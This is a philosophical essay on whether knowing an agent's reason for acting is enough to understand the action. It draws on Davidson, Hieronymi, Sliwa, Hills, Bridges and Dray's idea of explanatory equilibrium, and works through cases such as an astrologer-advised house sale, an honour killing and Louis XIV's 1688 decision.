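# Explaining an Action by Its Reasons and Understanding It

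## Reasons for acting, explanations of actions, and understanding

People usually explain what someone did by giving the person's reason for doing it. They say, for example, that she left early because the babysitter had to go home, or that he sold the car because he needed cash. Philosophers call this a *reasons explanation*, one that cites the consideration in light of which the agent (the person acting) did it. Nobody explains explosions or tides this way, because they have causes but no reasons of their own. Interest in reasons explanations grew out of Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), and there is now a large literature on them in the philosophy of action and in ethics.

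Someone can correctly explain an action by its reasons and still find the explanation unsatisfying. For example, a man asked why his brother sold his house may answer, correctly, that an astrologer advised it, and then add, "but I don't understand it". He knows the reason, since he has just given it. He may want more facts, such as what the astrologer foretold, or he may only be expressing disapproval. But he may also mean literally that he has the explanation and still does not understand the act. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. On one view, with roots in Davidson's paper, anyone who knows the agent's reason already understands the action. Others think understanding requires more, but they disagree about what. Some say the act must fit the agent's own principles, some that an observer must be able to see some good in it, and others that the observer must grasp the agent's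 point of view or way of life.

### Three kinds of reason

A *normative reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason*, also called "the reason for which she acted", is the consideration in light of which the agent acted. An *explanatory reason* is any fact that helps explain why the agent acted. Many philosophers used to treat "motivating" and "explanatory" as two labels for one kind of reason. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argued for separating them because they play different roles. A motivating reason is a premise in the agent's reasoning, if she did any, while an explanatory reason is part of someone's answer to why she acted, and she need never have thought of it.

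A man oversleeps and misses a nine o'clock lecture. That he overslept is an explanatory reason for his missing it, but not a reason for which he missed it, because he was asleep and did not miss it in the light of anything. (Alvarez has a similar case in Angie, who does not go to a party because she forgot.) When he wakes up, he takes a taxi to the university because he believes the next lecture starts at ten, but the lecturer cancelled it the night before. His motivating reason for taking the taxi is that the lecture starts at ten. Since that is false, it does not count in favour of the ride, and we may suppose that nothing else does either, so he has no normative reason to take it. A fact about him explains the ride, namely that he believed the lecture would start at ten.

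The stock example in the literature is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe that she has been unfaithful. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), his motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, and the explanatory reason is that he believes she was unfaithful. Whether or not infidelity could ever count in favour of murder, he has no normative reason to kill her, because she is innocent.

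One fact can also play all three roles. In Alvarez's example, a drop in temperature is a reason for her to bring in her tulips, the reason for which her neighbour brings in hers, and the reason why Alvarez's tulips died after she left them outside. So which kind of reason a fact is depends on the question being asked, and the three kinds are not three sorts of object.

Philosophers have long disagreed about what motivating reasons are. Davidson took the agent's reason to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. Most philosophers now hold that it is what the agent believes, a fact or a proposition, though Freitag, in *Reasons and 'because'*, has recently defended the mental-state view. They also disagree about cases of error. Alvarez would say that the man in the taxi had only an apparent reason, while others let a false consideration count as a reason for which someone acts. Sandis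 (2019), in *Are Reasons Like Shampoo?*, doubts that there is a single concept of a reason for action to argue over. Here, false considerations count as motivating reasons. The choice makes little difference to the puzzle. The brother who cannot understand the house sale will not understand it any better if he hears that the reason was a belief about the astrologer's advice rather than the advice itself.

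An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives several explanations of why Jess goes to the hospital: she went to reassure her father, she always goes on Tuesdays, she is a dutiful daughter, and her father was in intensive care. Only the last gives a motivating reason. The others give a goal, a habit and a character trait. But each is supposed to make her act intelligible to a third person "given certain background assumptions". Here the assumptions are so ordinary that nobody notices making them: people care about their parents, intensive care means danger, and a visit can comfort. Someone who lacked them could learn all four explanations and remain as baffled as before. Similarly, the man whose brother sold the house may have a true explanation of the sale but lack the background he needs to understand it.

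### Knowing why and understanding why

Knowing *that* something happened is easy enough. The man knows that his brother no longer owns the house when he sees a stranger's name on the bell. He knows *why* when he also knows a correct explanation, and he can learn from one sentence over the telephone that his brother sold the house because an astrologer advised it.

*Understanding why* seems to take more than knowing why. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives sharper examples, in which the person knows the fact that explains the event. Bradford Skow imagines someone who knows that the litmus paper turned red because it went into acid, but doesn't understand why it turned red because she has no idea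 how acid does that to litmus. Duncan Pritchard thinks that a person who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides will keep asking questions until she has some grasp of how the cause produces the effect.

Alison Hills has tried to explain what is missing, with an example closer to human conduct. Someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give money to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. Hills holds that to understand why giving is right, this person needs "cognitive control" over the connection, which shows in their ability to draw further inferences from it.

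Similarly, if the man understood why his brother sold the house, we would expect him to have something to say about similar cases. Would his brother have sold it on the advice of a different astrologer, or of a neighbour? Would he have given up his job if the same astrologer had advised that? A man who can only repeat "because the astrologer advised it" knows something true about his brother, but it does little to help him answer these questions.

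Not everyone accepts the gap. Stephen Grimm points out that people seem to understand why their eyes are watering when they know that they are chopping onions, although few could describe the mechanism. If understanding always required knowing the mechanism, we would have little everyday understanding. Others would grant the onion-chopper some understanding, though perhaps not much. Kareem Khalifa goes further and holds that understanding is just knowledge of a correct explanation, so good theories of explanation and knowledge would leave nothing more to study about understanding.

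Grimm adds an everyday case in which you arrive late for a meeting, say "traffic", and the other person understands at once. He thinks this succeeds because the hearer already has the right conceptual scaffolding. That is plausible, but it also means that an explanation that works for one hearer may fail for another. "Traffic" is enough for someone who knows about roads and rush hours. "The astrologer advised it" may be enough for a hearer who consults an astrologer every spring, but the man on the telephone may understand no more than he did before. The case shows that one word can convey understanding, but it leaves open what the scaffolding consists of when the thing to be understood is an action.

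In what follows, *knowing why* someone acted means knowing a correct explanation of the act. *Understanding why* means grasping how the reason bears on the act well enough to see what that reason would and would not lead the agent to do in other circumstances. It remains an open question whether knowing the agent's reason is sometimes, or always, enough for this understanding.

We can also understand a person or a practice, where there is no single event to explain. Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, follows Michael Hannon in distinguishing explanatory understanding, which is roughly the grasp of a correct explanation, from "objectual" understanding, which is the grasp of enough of the relations that hold a whole domain together. People care about being understood in this wider sense. Dishaw (2024) observes in *Being Understood* that we often want others to understand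 us, not merely to believe us. For example, a woman whose friends believe everything she says about why she left her husband may still complain, with some justification, that none of them understands her.

Understanding a practice may involve connecting it with more than one individual's reasons. To make sense of a medieval knight at prayer, an observer may have to connect his praying with what honour, duty and salvation meant to him. Peter Winch had this kind of case in mind when he wrote about understanding other societies. Someone who says "I don't understand it" about a man consulting an astrologer may mean the act, the man, or the practice of consulting astrologers, and an answer that explains one of these may not explain the others.

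The question of how explaining relates to understanding goes back to a nineteenth-century German debate about method. The historian Johann Gustav Droysen held that natural science explains (*erklären*) while history understands (*verstehen*), and Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) became the best-known advocate of the idea that the human sciences, including history, have their own focus. For Dilthey they deal with lived experience, which includes emotion and will as well as belief. On Frederick Beiser's reading, he thought that we understand an episode in someone's life only when we see what part it plays in realising that person's basic values. Max Weber brought *Verstehen* into sociology as the study of the meaning that an action has for the person who performs it, though he seems to have thought that it could be united with causal explanation. A reasons explanation has features of both explanation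 and understanding. It answers a "why?" question, as explanations do, but it does so by citing what the agent took to favour the act, which is much of what Dilthey and Weber wanted understanding to grasp. Still, *Verstehen* requires more than knowing the agent's reason, since the man puzzled by his brother knows the reason and still lacks *Verstehen*.

Understanding an act is also different from agreeing with it, excusing it or predicting it. Agreement involves thinking that the agent had good reason to act as he did. In another early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Galahad sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and wants to destroy them. Anyone can follow why he does this without thinking he has good reason to. To excuse someone, in J. L. Austin's sense, is to admit that he did wrong but plead that something such as ignorance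 or mistake removes some or all of the blame. A person may understand an act completely and find no such plea to make. A neighbour who has watched Jess set off for the hospital every Tuesday can predict next Tuesday's trip without knowing why she goes, although Stuart reports that some philosophers identify one practical kind of understanding with abilities to predict and control.

### Three test cases

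Any account of what it takes to understand an action should address each of the following cases. In all of them, the listener has a correct explanation of the action in terms of the agent's reason.

A woman crosses the road to avoid a dog. Avoiding the dog is her goal, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes goals from motivating reasons because a goal is not a consideration in light of which someone acts. Her motivating reason is that there is a dog on the pavement ahead. Most listeners will ask nothing more. They know that dogs sometimes bite and that crossing a road takes little effort, and they fill in the rest without noticing.

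A small change to the example, however, brings the puzzle back. Suppose the dog is an elderly spaniel asleep behind a gate, or the woman breeds dogs for a living. Her reason is the same and the explanation is just as correct, but a listener may well wonder what she thought the dog was going to do. An account of understanding therefore has to explain why the reason alone is normally enough here, and why it sometimes is not.

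A man sells his house because an astrologer advised him to. His reason is that she advised it, and unlike Othello's reason, it is true. The listener can find no factual mistake in the reason itself, but he fails to see how an astrologer's advice could bear on the sale of a house.

A *principle of action* is the general standard by which an agent takes a certain kind of consideration to call for a certain kind of act. This man's principle might be to take any step in money matters that is advised by an astrologer who has read his chart. The woman who avoids the dog has a principle too, but nobody needs to state it. In the case of the house, the listener can state the principle correctly and still be puzzled. He may wonder how a man who compares prices before he buys a kettle could trust an astrologer with his home, or what anyone could see in favor of living by such a rule. Philosophers can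 disagree about whether stating the principle has removed the original puzzle, so that these are new questions, or has only shifted the puzzle from the act to the principle.

A father kills his daughter because he believes that honour requires it. His motivating reason is that honour requires her death, and an explanatory reason is that he believes it does. Hardly any reader will think that this gives him a normative reason to kill her, even if his neighbours do.

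The father can usefully be compared with Othello. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry credits Othello with two considerations, that Desdemona has been unfaithful and that killing her is a fitting way to restore his reputation. Philosophers who discuss the case mostly focus on the first, because it is false and they want to know how a falsehood can be a reason. But the father may be right about everything his daughter has done and about what his neighbours now say of the family. Learning this would hardly make the killing easier to understand for a listener who could not understand it before.

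The listener may also follow every step of the father's reasoning and see how the code leads to his conclusion. He may still say that he cannot understand how the demands of honour could outweigh a father's love for his child, or what the father must mean by "honour" if killing her restores it. He may be unable to think through the father's reasoning as something he might act on himself, and he may add that he does not want to. It is not obvious whether he lacks something that a fuller account of the father could give him, or whether he understands the killing well enough and recoils from it.

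## The view that knowing the agent's reason is understanding the act

On the simplest view, someone who knows the reason for which an agent acted fully understands the act. The listener who follows the father's reasoning and recoils therefore already understands the killing, because he wanted to know why the father did it and now does. If he still says that he cannot understand it, he is expressing horror or asking a different question, such as how anyone comes to believe in such a code.

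This view has much in its favor. A jury that learns that a man poisoned his aunt for her money can understand the murder without knowing anything more, although no juror thinks the money made it right. Phillips (2021), in *From the agent's point of view*, describes someone who stares into a tree because he thinks there is a golden oriole in it, when in fact a loudspeaker in the branches is playing the bird's song. Once we learn what he believes, we see the point of his staring. Phillips argues, without claiming to prove it, that a real bird would make no difference to this kind of understanding. His opponents reply that we may understand an act differently when the agent is responding to a genuine reason. But even they should grant that we understand the mistaken birdwatcher, and that people who find birds dull can understand him too.

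### Davidson's account

In a 1963 paper, Davidson asks how giving an agent's reason for an action explains that action. He calls this kind of explanation a *rationalization*, without implying that the agent made the reason up afterwards. At its centre is what he calls a *primary reason*, which consists of a pro-attitude and a belief. A pro-attitude is any favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, such as a want, an urge, a moral view or a long-term goal. The belief is that the action is of that kind.

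The woman who crosses the road has a pro-attitude towards actions that keep her away from dogs, and she believes that crossing now is such an action. Speakers seldom mention both the attitude and the belief. "There was a dog" is normally enough because the listener can infer the attitude, and "she hates dogs" is enough for someone who can see the dog.

Davidson also requires the explanation to show something that the agent saw, or thought she saw, in the act. This may be any feature or consequence of it that she wanted, "held dear, thought dutiful, beneficial, obligatory, or agreeable". The consequence the woman wanted was to have a road between her and the dog. So her reason explains what she did only under some descriptions. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light the room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Wanting light explains why he turned on the light, but he had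 no reason for alerting the burglar. Similarly, if the woman makes a cyclist brake as she steps off the kerb, the dog is her reason for crossing but not for holding up the cyclist.

A primary reason also justifies the act, but only in a thin sense, which Davidson calls anaemic. From the woman's point of view, there was something to be said for crossing, even if her fear of dogs was not sensible or crossing was not the best thing to do. In the same sense, from the father's point of view, there was something to be said for killing his daughter. A reader can accept this without thinking that there was really anything to be said for it.

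So far nothing guarantees that the explanation is true. Suppose the woman has also been meaning to buy a newspaper, and the shop is across the road. She now has two primary reasons that would each make sense of her crossing, but she crosses because of the dog and walks straight past the shop. If a neighbour says that she crossed to buy a newspaper, his explanation fits everything she wanted and believed, but it is false. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, sets out Davidson's argument from such cases. An agent may have a reason that would rationalize her act without acting for that reason. A reasons explanation must therefore also connect the reason with what she did, and the best candidate is a causal connection. In Davidson's view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* puts it, nothing else can account for the fact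 that only one of our many reasons is the reason we acted. He was arguing against an orthodoxy inspired by Wittgenstein, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, tied causal explanation to law-like regularities such as those behind a whistling kettle.

The causal claim matters to whether an explanation is true, but hardly to whether it makes sense. The neighbour with the newspaper story finds the crossing intelligible, but he is wrong about it. So a defender of the simple view should require a listener both to see what favoured the act in the agent's eyes and to be right that she acted because of it.

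Not everyone thinks that the "because" has to be causal. Fritts accepts Davidson's challenge but tries to meet it with the relation of part to whole. Someone cracks eggs because she is making an omelette, and the cracking makes sense as a part of what she is already doing. *Human agency, reasons, and inter-subjective understanding* objects instead that the causal picture requires us to ascribe inner states to other people before we can make sense of their movements. This seems to misdescribe ordinary experience, since anyone watching the woman simply sees her avoiding the dog. But a defender of the simple view can take either side in these disputes, because he needs only some difference between the reason an agent acted on and the reasons she merely had.

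### The question the agent settles

Davidson later found a case that his account could not handle. A climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the danger and believes that he would be safer if he let go, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. This desire and belief would rationalize letting go, and they cause his hand to open, but he never chose to open it. An observer could know all this and still be wrong to say, "he let go because it was safer for him". Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

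Hieronymi (2011), in *Reasons for Action*, thinks the example shows that the account leaves out the agent's own treatment of a consideration as a reason. She proposes that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question, or that someone takes to bear on it. An agent faces the question whether to do something, often without putting it into words. In Hieronymi's example, Erin leaves the room because the meeting is over. Erin takes the end of the meeting to settle whether to leave, forms the intention to leave in settling that question, and carries out the intention. Hieronymi offers this whole complex fact as the explanation. The explanation holds even if the meeting is still going on, because Erin still took its end to settle the question. It doesn't fit the climber, who never settled whether to let go.

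For Davidson, the listener has to know which attitude and belief caused the woman to cross. Hieronymi thinks he has to know something the woman did, namely that she took the dog as settling whether to cross. Hieronymi leaves open whether this explanation is causal.

Hieronymi's account also helps identify what the man on the telephone is missing. He knows that his brother took the astrologer's advice to settle whether to sell, but cannot see how it could have done so. Hieronymi admits that she has not explained why an agent takes a given consideration to count in favour of an action. She compares her account to saying that Erin won a match because she earned more points than her opponent. This is true and may tell us nothing new, but any better explanation of the win has to explain how Erin earned those points. Similarly, a fuller explanation of the sale would have to explain how the advice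 came to settle the question for the brother. A defender of the simple view could reply that this would explain the brother's faith in astrologers, and that the sale itself needs no further explanation. Whether this reply succeeds depends on what it takes, in general, to understand why something is so.

### Is understanding why just knowing why?

Sliwa (2014) argues in *Understanding and Knowing* that a person understands why something happened if and only if she knows why it happened. Some philosophers deny that understanding requires knowledge. In an example from Hills, a pupil happens to receive the only accurate copy in a batch of bad history textbooks, reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths, and concludes that Stalin was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but does not know why, because the pupil could easily have received an inaccurate copy.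 Sliwa answers that people often know things through luck of this kind. For example, a detective who notices the decisive clue only because a spider walks over it still knows who committed the murder.

The house sale depends on the other half of Sliwa's claim, that knowing why is enough for understanding why. In Pritchard's standard counterexample, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The son has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he seems to know why the house burned down without understanding why. Sliwa replies that father and son learn different things from the same words. The father can now rule out arson, a dropped cigarette and an unattended heater, whereas the son may learn only that nobody started the fire on purpose. The father understands better why the house burned down because he knows more about why it did. If the son has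 no idea what faulty wiring might be, he does not know that it caused the fire, only that the sentence he heard is true. Sliwa thinks this is often what people mean when they say that someone knows why but does not understand why.

Hills denies that such knowledge is enough. She also requires "cognitive control", which is the ability to explain in one's own words why giving to charity is right, to follow another person's explanation, and to draw the conclusion from the reason oneself, in this case and in similar ones. Sliwa objects, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, that this list is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-hand experience. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, sides with Sliwa and argues that grasping why something is so is itself a way of knowing why. Palmira (2019) argues that Sliwa's view leads to an infinite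 regress and that her evidence from the way people talk also fits the opposing view.

The man on the telephone knows his brother's reason only because someone told him. He knows what astrologers are and what it is to take advice, so he knows more than just that a sentence is true. Sliwa should therefore say that the man understands the sale, though not very well. When the man says "I don't understand it", there is something about the sale he has yet to learn, such as what his brother thinks the stars have to do with houses.

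For Hills, the man does not yet understand the sale if he cannot say what his brother would do in similar cases. But more testimony may be all he needs. Suppose a small girl who has grown up with a friendly labrador hears that the woman crossed the road because of the dog. She can repeat this, but it means little to her. Her mother then adds that some dogs bite and that the woman is afraid of them. The girl can now work out that the woman would also cross to avoid an Alsatian, but not a cat. Sliwa can point out that one more piece of knowledge was enough, while Hills can point out that we credit the girl with understanding only when she can work out new cases by herself.

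The two views differ more clearly if the man learns a general rule, that his brother does whatever the astrologer says about money. He can then conclude that his brother would sell, explain the sale to the neighbours, and say what his brother would do if the astrologer recommended gold. He has most of the abilities on Hills's list, but he may be as baffled as before. I think this is because Hills designed her list for a different kind of conclusion. Someone who understands why giving to charity is right accepts that it is right. The man concludes only *that* his brother will sell. He would never draw his brother's own conclusion, *to* sell, from an astrologer's advice.

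In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw argues that in moral understanding we grasp how a consideration supports an action, and that this differs from grasping why some moral statement is true. If understanding an action is similar, the man needs to see how the advice supports selling the house. He thinks it doesn't support selling at all, so at most he can see how his brother took it to support selling. A rule for predicting his brother does not show him that, and it is unclear whether further facts about the sale would.

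### Are there more reasons to find?

Defenders of the simple view say that in cases like this, someone who has the reason and is still puzzled has only part of it, and that the puzzle will go away when he learns the rest. An example in Bridges's *Beyond 'Rationalism'* (2023) shows how easily this can happen. An eight-year-old boy comes into the house and, when asked why, says that it is raining. The listener assumes that he wants to stay dry, but he has come in for his boots so that he can stamp in the puddles. The listener is right that the boy is responding to the rain but wrong about his reason. Bridges concludes that to give someone's reason is to identify the point that the act has for him, and that a bare fact like the rain does this only when the listener already knows or guesses what he is after.

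This diagnosis easily fits the woman who breeds dogs. Her avoiding a dog is puzzling until we learn that there is kennel cough in the neighbourhood and she has a litter of puppies at home. The house sale may be similar. "The astrologer advised it" leaves out what the brother hoped to gain. Perhaps the astrologer told him that whoever owned the house in the spring would lose a fortune, and he wanted to avoid the loss. With that added, the sale looks much more like other people's sales, although the man on the telephone may think no better of astrology.

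The diagnosis works less well when what is missing is not one of the agent's own reasons. Suppose the woman who crosses to avoid a sleeping spaniel does so because a dog bit her when she was four. Knowing this helps us understand her, but the bite need not be a reason for which she crosses, and she may not remember it. In the terms used here, it is an explanatory reason and not a motivating one. A defender can include the bite in a fuller explanation, but must then give up the claim that learning more of the agent's own reasons will always supply the missing understanding.

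A more serious difficulty is that an agent's reasons come to an end. Bridges follows Aristotle in holding that we do some things for the sake of other things, but that this must stop at some end that seems worth pursuing in itself. Fritts, too, thinks it plausible that some activities are their own reason. Once the listener has heard about such an end, there is no further reason to give him. If the eight-year-old's father cannot see the point of stamping in puddles, his son can only tell him that it is fun. The father who kills his daughter may want honour for its own sake, and a listener who is puzzled by that is not missing a reason he could still learn. The defender then has to give his other answer, that the listener understands the killing and is merely appalled by it. This may be true, but the diagnosis gives us no grounds for believing it. If every report of puzzlement counts either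 as a sign of missing reasons or as an expression of distaste, it is hard to see what could count against the simple view.

### Why this and not something else?

Another objection applies to acts that nobody finds strange. The woman could have turned back, or waited in a doorway until the dog had gone. The dog was as good a reason for either as for crossing, so her reason does not seem to explain why she crossed rather than turning back or waiting.

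Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and practical reason, thought that we usually have several options, with reasons for each and no option with stronger reasons than all the others. He was arguing against what he called the rationalist conception, on which people typically act as they do because they see the strongest reason for it. A rationalist thinks that if I saw equal reasons for two options, my reasons could not explain why I took one rather than the other, and so could not explain why I took it at all. Raz rejects this conclusion. But as Bridges reconstructs his argument, he agrees that a complete explanation of an act must include why the agent did it rather than the alternatives. Since her reasons usually cannot explain this, they are only part of the explanation. The rest comes from the will, for example from a liking for one option that no reason requires her to have. If Raz is right,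 the listener who knows that the woman crossed because of the dog knows only part of why she crossed, and the same is true of nearly everything people do.

Bridges replies that explaining an act does not require explaining this contrast. He imagines a woman who says that she drove downtown to get a haircut. If asked why she didn't take the train, she could answer that the trains hardly run any more, and if asked why not, she could cite the way the mayor handled the budget. All of this bears on why she drove, but a listener might be satisfied with the haircut as an explanation or might want to hear about the mayor. It makes no sense to call an explanation complete or incomplete until we know which gap in someone's understanding it is meant to fill.

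Bridges argues that a reasons explanation is meant to show what end an act serves, and several acts can usually serve the same end. He baked a cake to thank a neighbour, but a bottle of wine would have done as well. A reason for believing something is also a reason against believing anything incompatible with it, but his reason for baking the cake was equally a reason for buying the wine. So an explanation that cites this reason is not defective for leaving open why he chose the cake.

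One might also ask for the agent's grounds for judging the act good on the whole. Bridges thought that the cake would serve as thanks and that baking it would not interfere with anything else he cared about. For example, he had not promised his wife to save the flour. But the wine also met these conditions, so even this fuller explanation does not show why he chose the cake over the wine. Bridges can find no kind of explanation that relies partly on the agent's reasons and must also show why the agent did one thing rather than another. He suspects that Raz, like the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, wants an explanation to give prior conditions that guarantee the act.

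I find this convincing for the cake and the dog. We understand why the woman crossed, even if nothing explains why she did not turn back instead. Sometimes we can explain why a person did one thing rather than another, as with the trains, and a listener may want that explanation, but he can understand the crossing without it.

The father's case is harder because his alternatives do not serve the same end. Hieronymi mentions Jason Dickenson's related objection that Davidson cannot explain why an agent acted for only one of two reasons she recognised. This hardly matters for the dog and the newspaper. But the father presumably saw his love for his daughter as a reason to spare her, and the listener wants to know how honour could outweigh it. Saying that honour caused him to act, or that he took it to settle the question, does not explain this. Bridges accepts that when ends compete, an agent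 often needs a different way of judging an act good on the whole from the one in the cake example. By that standard, "honour required it" is incomplete until we know how the father weighed honour against his daughter's life.

The father may answer, for instance, that a man must put honour before everything else, including his children. Davidson could count this among the father's pro-attitudes. But it is more general than his reason for this killing, since it also bears on what he would do if a son disgraced the family, or if he disgraced it himself. If the father would forgive himself or the son, the listener has a new reason to be puzzled, despite having been right about why the father killed his daughter.

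## Explanatory equilibrium: matching the act to the agent's reasoning

Davidson would count a principle of action, such as the father's rule about honour, as one more pro-attitude. Six years before Davidson's paper, William Dray had treated principles as separate from beliefs and wants in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). Dray thought that we explain an act by showing that it was the thing to do, given the agent's beliefs, wants and principles. The act puzzles us until we can see this, and then we know what the agent was trying to do.

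Dray was arguing against the *covering law model* of explanation, which Karl Popper had proposed and Hempel defended at length in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). On this model, we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and a description of the circumstances. For example, a rod lengthened because it was copper, it was heated, and copper rods lengthen when heated. Popper thought that explanations of human actions also rely on laws, though these are usually too trivial to state. On his view, a historian who says that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because he was ambitious and energetic is tacitly using some law about ambitious and energetic people. Dray replied that historians who ask why someone acted usually want to know the point of the act, and that a law does not show this.

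### Louis XIV's mistake

In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV withdrew his military pressure from Holland. This left William of Orange free to invade England and drive out James II, who had based his whole policy on Louis's friendship. The historian G. M. Trevelyan, whose account Dray uses as his main example, calls the withdrawal the greatest mistake of Louis's life and asks why he made it. A reader who knows only these facts will see no point in it. As far as she can tell, Louis should have kept the Dutch busy at home.

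Trevelyan gives the reader the facts she was missing. James had just refused Louis's help, and Louis was annoyed with him. But Louis had also wanted for twenty years to keep England weak through internal quarrels, and he expected that a landing by William would start a long civil war. Meanwhile he could strike at the Emperor in Germany and conquer Europe at his leisure. The reader can now reconstruct Louis's reasoning. A war in England would occupy both William and James while he attacked the Emperor, so he should let William go. This would have been sensible if he had been right about the civil war. The revolution in England proved unexpectedly solid, but his mistake does not spoil the explanation.

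Dray calls this a *rational explanation* and calls the reasoning a *calculation*. The agent need not have deliberated. The woman who sees a dog and crosses the road at once does so without deliberating, but we can still construct the calculation she would have gone through if she had had time, or would give if someone asked her later. She may have to construct it afterwards herself. Dray admits that this has its dangers. People who explain themselves afterwards can supply better reasons than the ones they had. The calculation also does not have to be a strict deduction. Louis's expectations made it reasonable for him to withdraw, but they did not prove that he should.

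Dray writes that the goal of a rational explanation is "a kind of logical equilibrium" in which an action matches a calculation. He later calls this "explanatory equilibrium", the name used here. (Elliott Sober uses "equilibrium explanation" for a different idea, explaining a system's state by showing that the system would have reached it from many starting points.) An act upsets the equilibrium when we cannot see its point from the considerations obvious to us. The historian restores it by correcting our assumptions about the agent. In Louis's case, Trevelyan has to add a false belief and an ambition but no strange principle, because most readers already accept that someone with two rivals may do well to let them fight each other.

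### Whose standards decide the match?

Dray arranges rational explanations on a scale, by how much we have to learn about the agent before the act makes sense. At the top we have to learn nothing, because the agent did what we would have done. A little lower, we need to know about the agent's unusual circumstances, for example that the woman who avoided the dog has puppies to protect from kennel cough. Lower still are agents with false beliefs, like Louis, and agents whose aims we do not share. At the bottom are people who act on principles we do not share. Even then, Dray says, we have a rational explanation if the act accords with the agent's principles.

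So far, the standards that count are the agent's. Dray thinks it is enough for the historian to show that Louis had reasons that would have been good if the situation had been as he imagined it. The historian does not have to show that Louis had a normative reason to withdraw.

But the inquirer has to judge whether the act follows from the agent's beliefs, aims and principles. Dray says that to explain an act, a historian must be able to "work" the agent's calculation, which means following it and seeing that it leads to the act. Recording the agent's stated reasons is not enough. Suppose the brother tells us that he sold his house because the astrologer told him to keep it. We have no calculation that ends in a sale until we learn something more, perhaps that he thinks the astrologer wishes him ill.

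The inquirer also starts from his own view of what is sensible. Dray thinks some historians go too far when they say that we must empty ourselves of our own outlook to understand people unlike us. We assume at first that the agent thought as we do, and drop an assumption only when we have positive evidence that he did not share it. A historian who wants to understand Disraeli therefore reads his letters, dispatches and speeches to find out what problem Disraeli thought he faced.

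Without this demand for evidence, equilibrium would be too easy to reach, because we can make any act match by inventing a principle that calls for it. Suppose we know only that the brother sold his house in March. Crediting him with a principle of selling houses in March would match the act without explaining it. We need some other sign that he holds the principle, such as his having once sold a car in March for no other apparent reason.

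Dray also thinks we should start by presuming that an act has a rationale, and keep looking for it even if the agent turns out to have had some very odd beliefs. In his words, we "give reasons if we can, and turn to empirical laws if we must". But he regards the claim that every action must have a rationale as a dogma. I. D. Jones, another historian Dray quotes, could find no logic in the confused year before the restoration of Charles II, when General Monck turned from a Cromwellian into a royalist, and thought it needed a psychologist's analysis rather than a historian's. Dray would let the historian borrow from psychology here, if psychology has anything useful to offer.

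### Principles and generalizations

The statement that the brother does whatever the astrologer says about money is a generalization about how he behaves. His principle, to take any step in money matters that the astrologer advises, is about what to do. Both cover the sale, but Dray thinks they explain it in different ways.

Dray's own example is Disraeli, who attacked the prime minister, Robert Peel, because Peel was ruining the landed class. A covering law theorist will say that this explanation commits the historian to the law that anyone who resembled Disraeli in certain respects would have done the same in a similar situation. Dray grants that if Peel's policy was a good reason for Disraeli to attack him, it was a good reason for anyone sufficiently like Disraeli in sufficiently similar circumstances. But suppose that another politician was just like Disraeli in these respects and did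 nothing. His inaction would refute the law, which states what such people do, but not the principle, because people do not always do the thing to do. Similarly, if the brother lost his nerve one day and ignored the astrologer, his principle would still explain the sale, although we would start to doubt that he held it if he ignored her often.

Dray thinks philosophers overlook this difference because we use the word "because" for both kinds of explanation. Trevelyan writes that it is no wonder that William, who had weak lungs, lived away from the London smoke whenever he could. This may mean that anyone with weak lungs would have done so, or that any *sensible* person with weak lungs would have. Both readings explain satisfactorily why William did it, but only the second presents it as a good idea.

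An explanation by someone's habits or character can likewise remove our surprise without showing the point of the act. Jones accounts for some of Oliver Cromwell's sudden political decisions by saying that he found it hard to plan, took fire from other people's ideas and waited for signs from Providence. Once we know this, the decisions look typical of Cromwell, but we still do not know his reasons for any of them. Dray remarks that "disposition" is a spectator's word. It would be odd for Cromwell to explain a decision by naming the disposition he was exercising. The man who knows only that his brother always follows the astrologer is a spectator too, and to learn the point of the sale he has to go through his brother's reasoning.

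### The astrologer's client

At first the man sees only a sound house, no debts and a brother who likes living there. These considerations give his brother no reason to sell, so the man asks for an explanation. He then learns that the astrologer had read his brother's chart and advised him to sell, that his brother wanted to protect his money, and that in money matters his brother's principle is to do what an astrologer who has read his chart advises. The sale follows from these facts. His brother was right about what the astrologer advised and applied the principle correctly, so the explanation meets Dray's standard.

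The man can now work out from his brother's point of view that selling was the thing to do. But he is not in the same position as the reader of Trevelyan. Once she had learned what Louis expected and wanted, nothing in the explanation remained strange to her, because she already accepted the principle Louis was using. The man has to take his brother's principle as given, so although the sale may no longer puzzle him, he still doesn't see how anyone could run his affairs by that principle.

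More facts about the brother may help. Perhaps the astrologer warned him before the last fall in house prices, and he thinks she can foresee the next one. His principle might then be to take advice from people who know what is coming. That principle is ordinary, and only his belief about astrologers is strange. Hempel discusses a similar case, in which a man walks round a ladder because he believes, without any evidence, that walking under it would bring him bad luck. Hempel thinks we can explain what the man did by citing his belief, without knowing why he holds it, and that the man may be acting reasonably given what he believes. If the brother's case is like this, he lacks evidence for his belief, but the way he makes decisions is no longer puzzling. His brother may still wonder how he came to trust astrologers.

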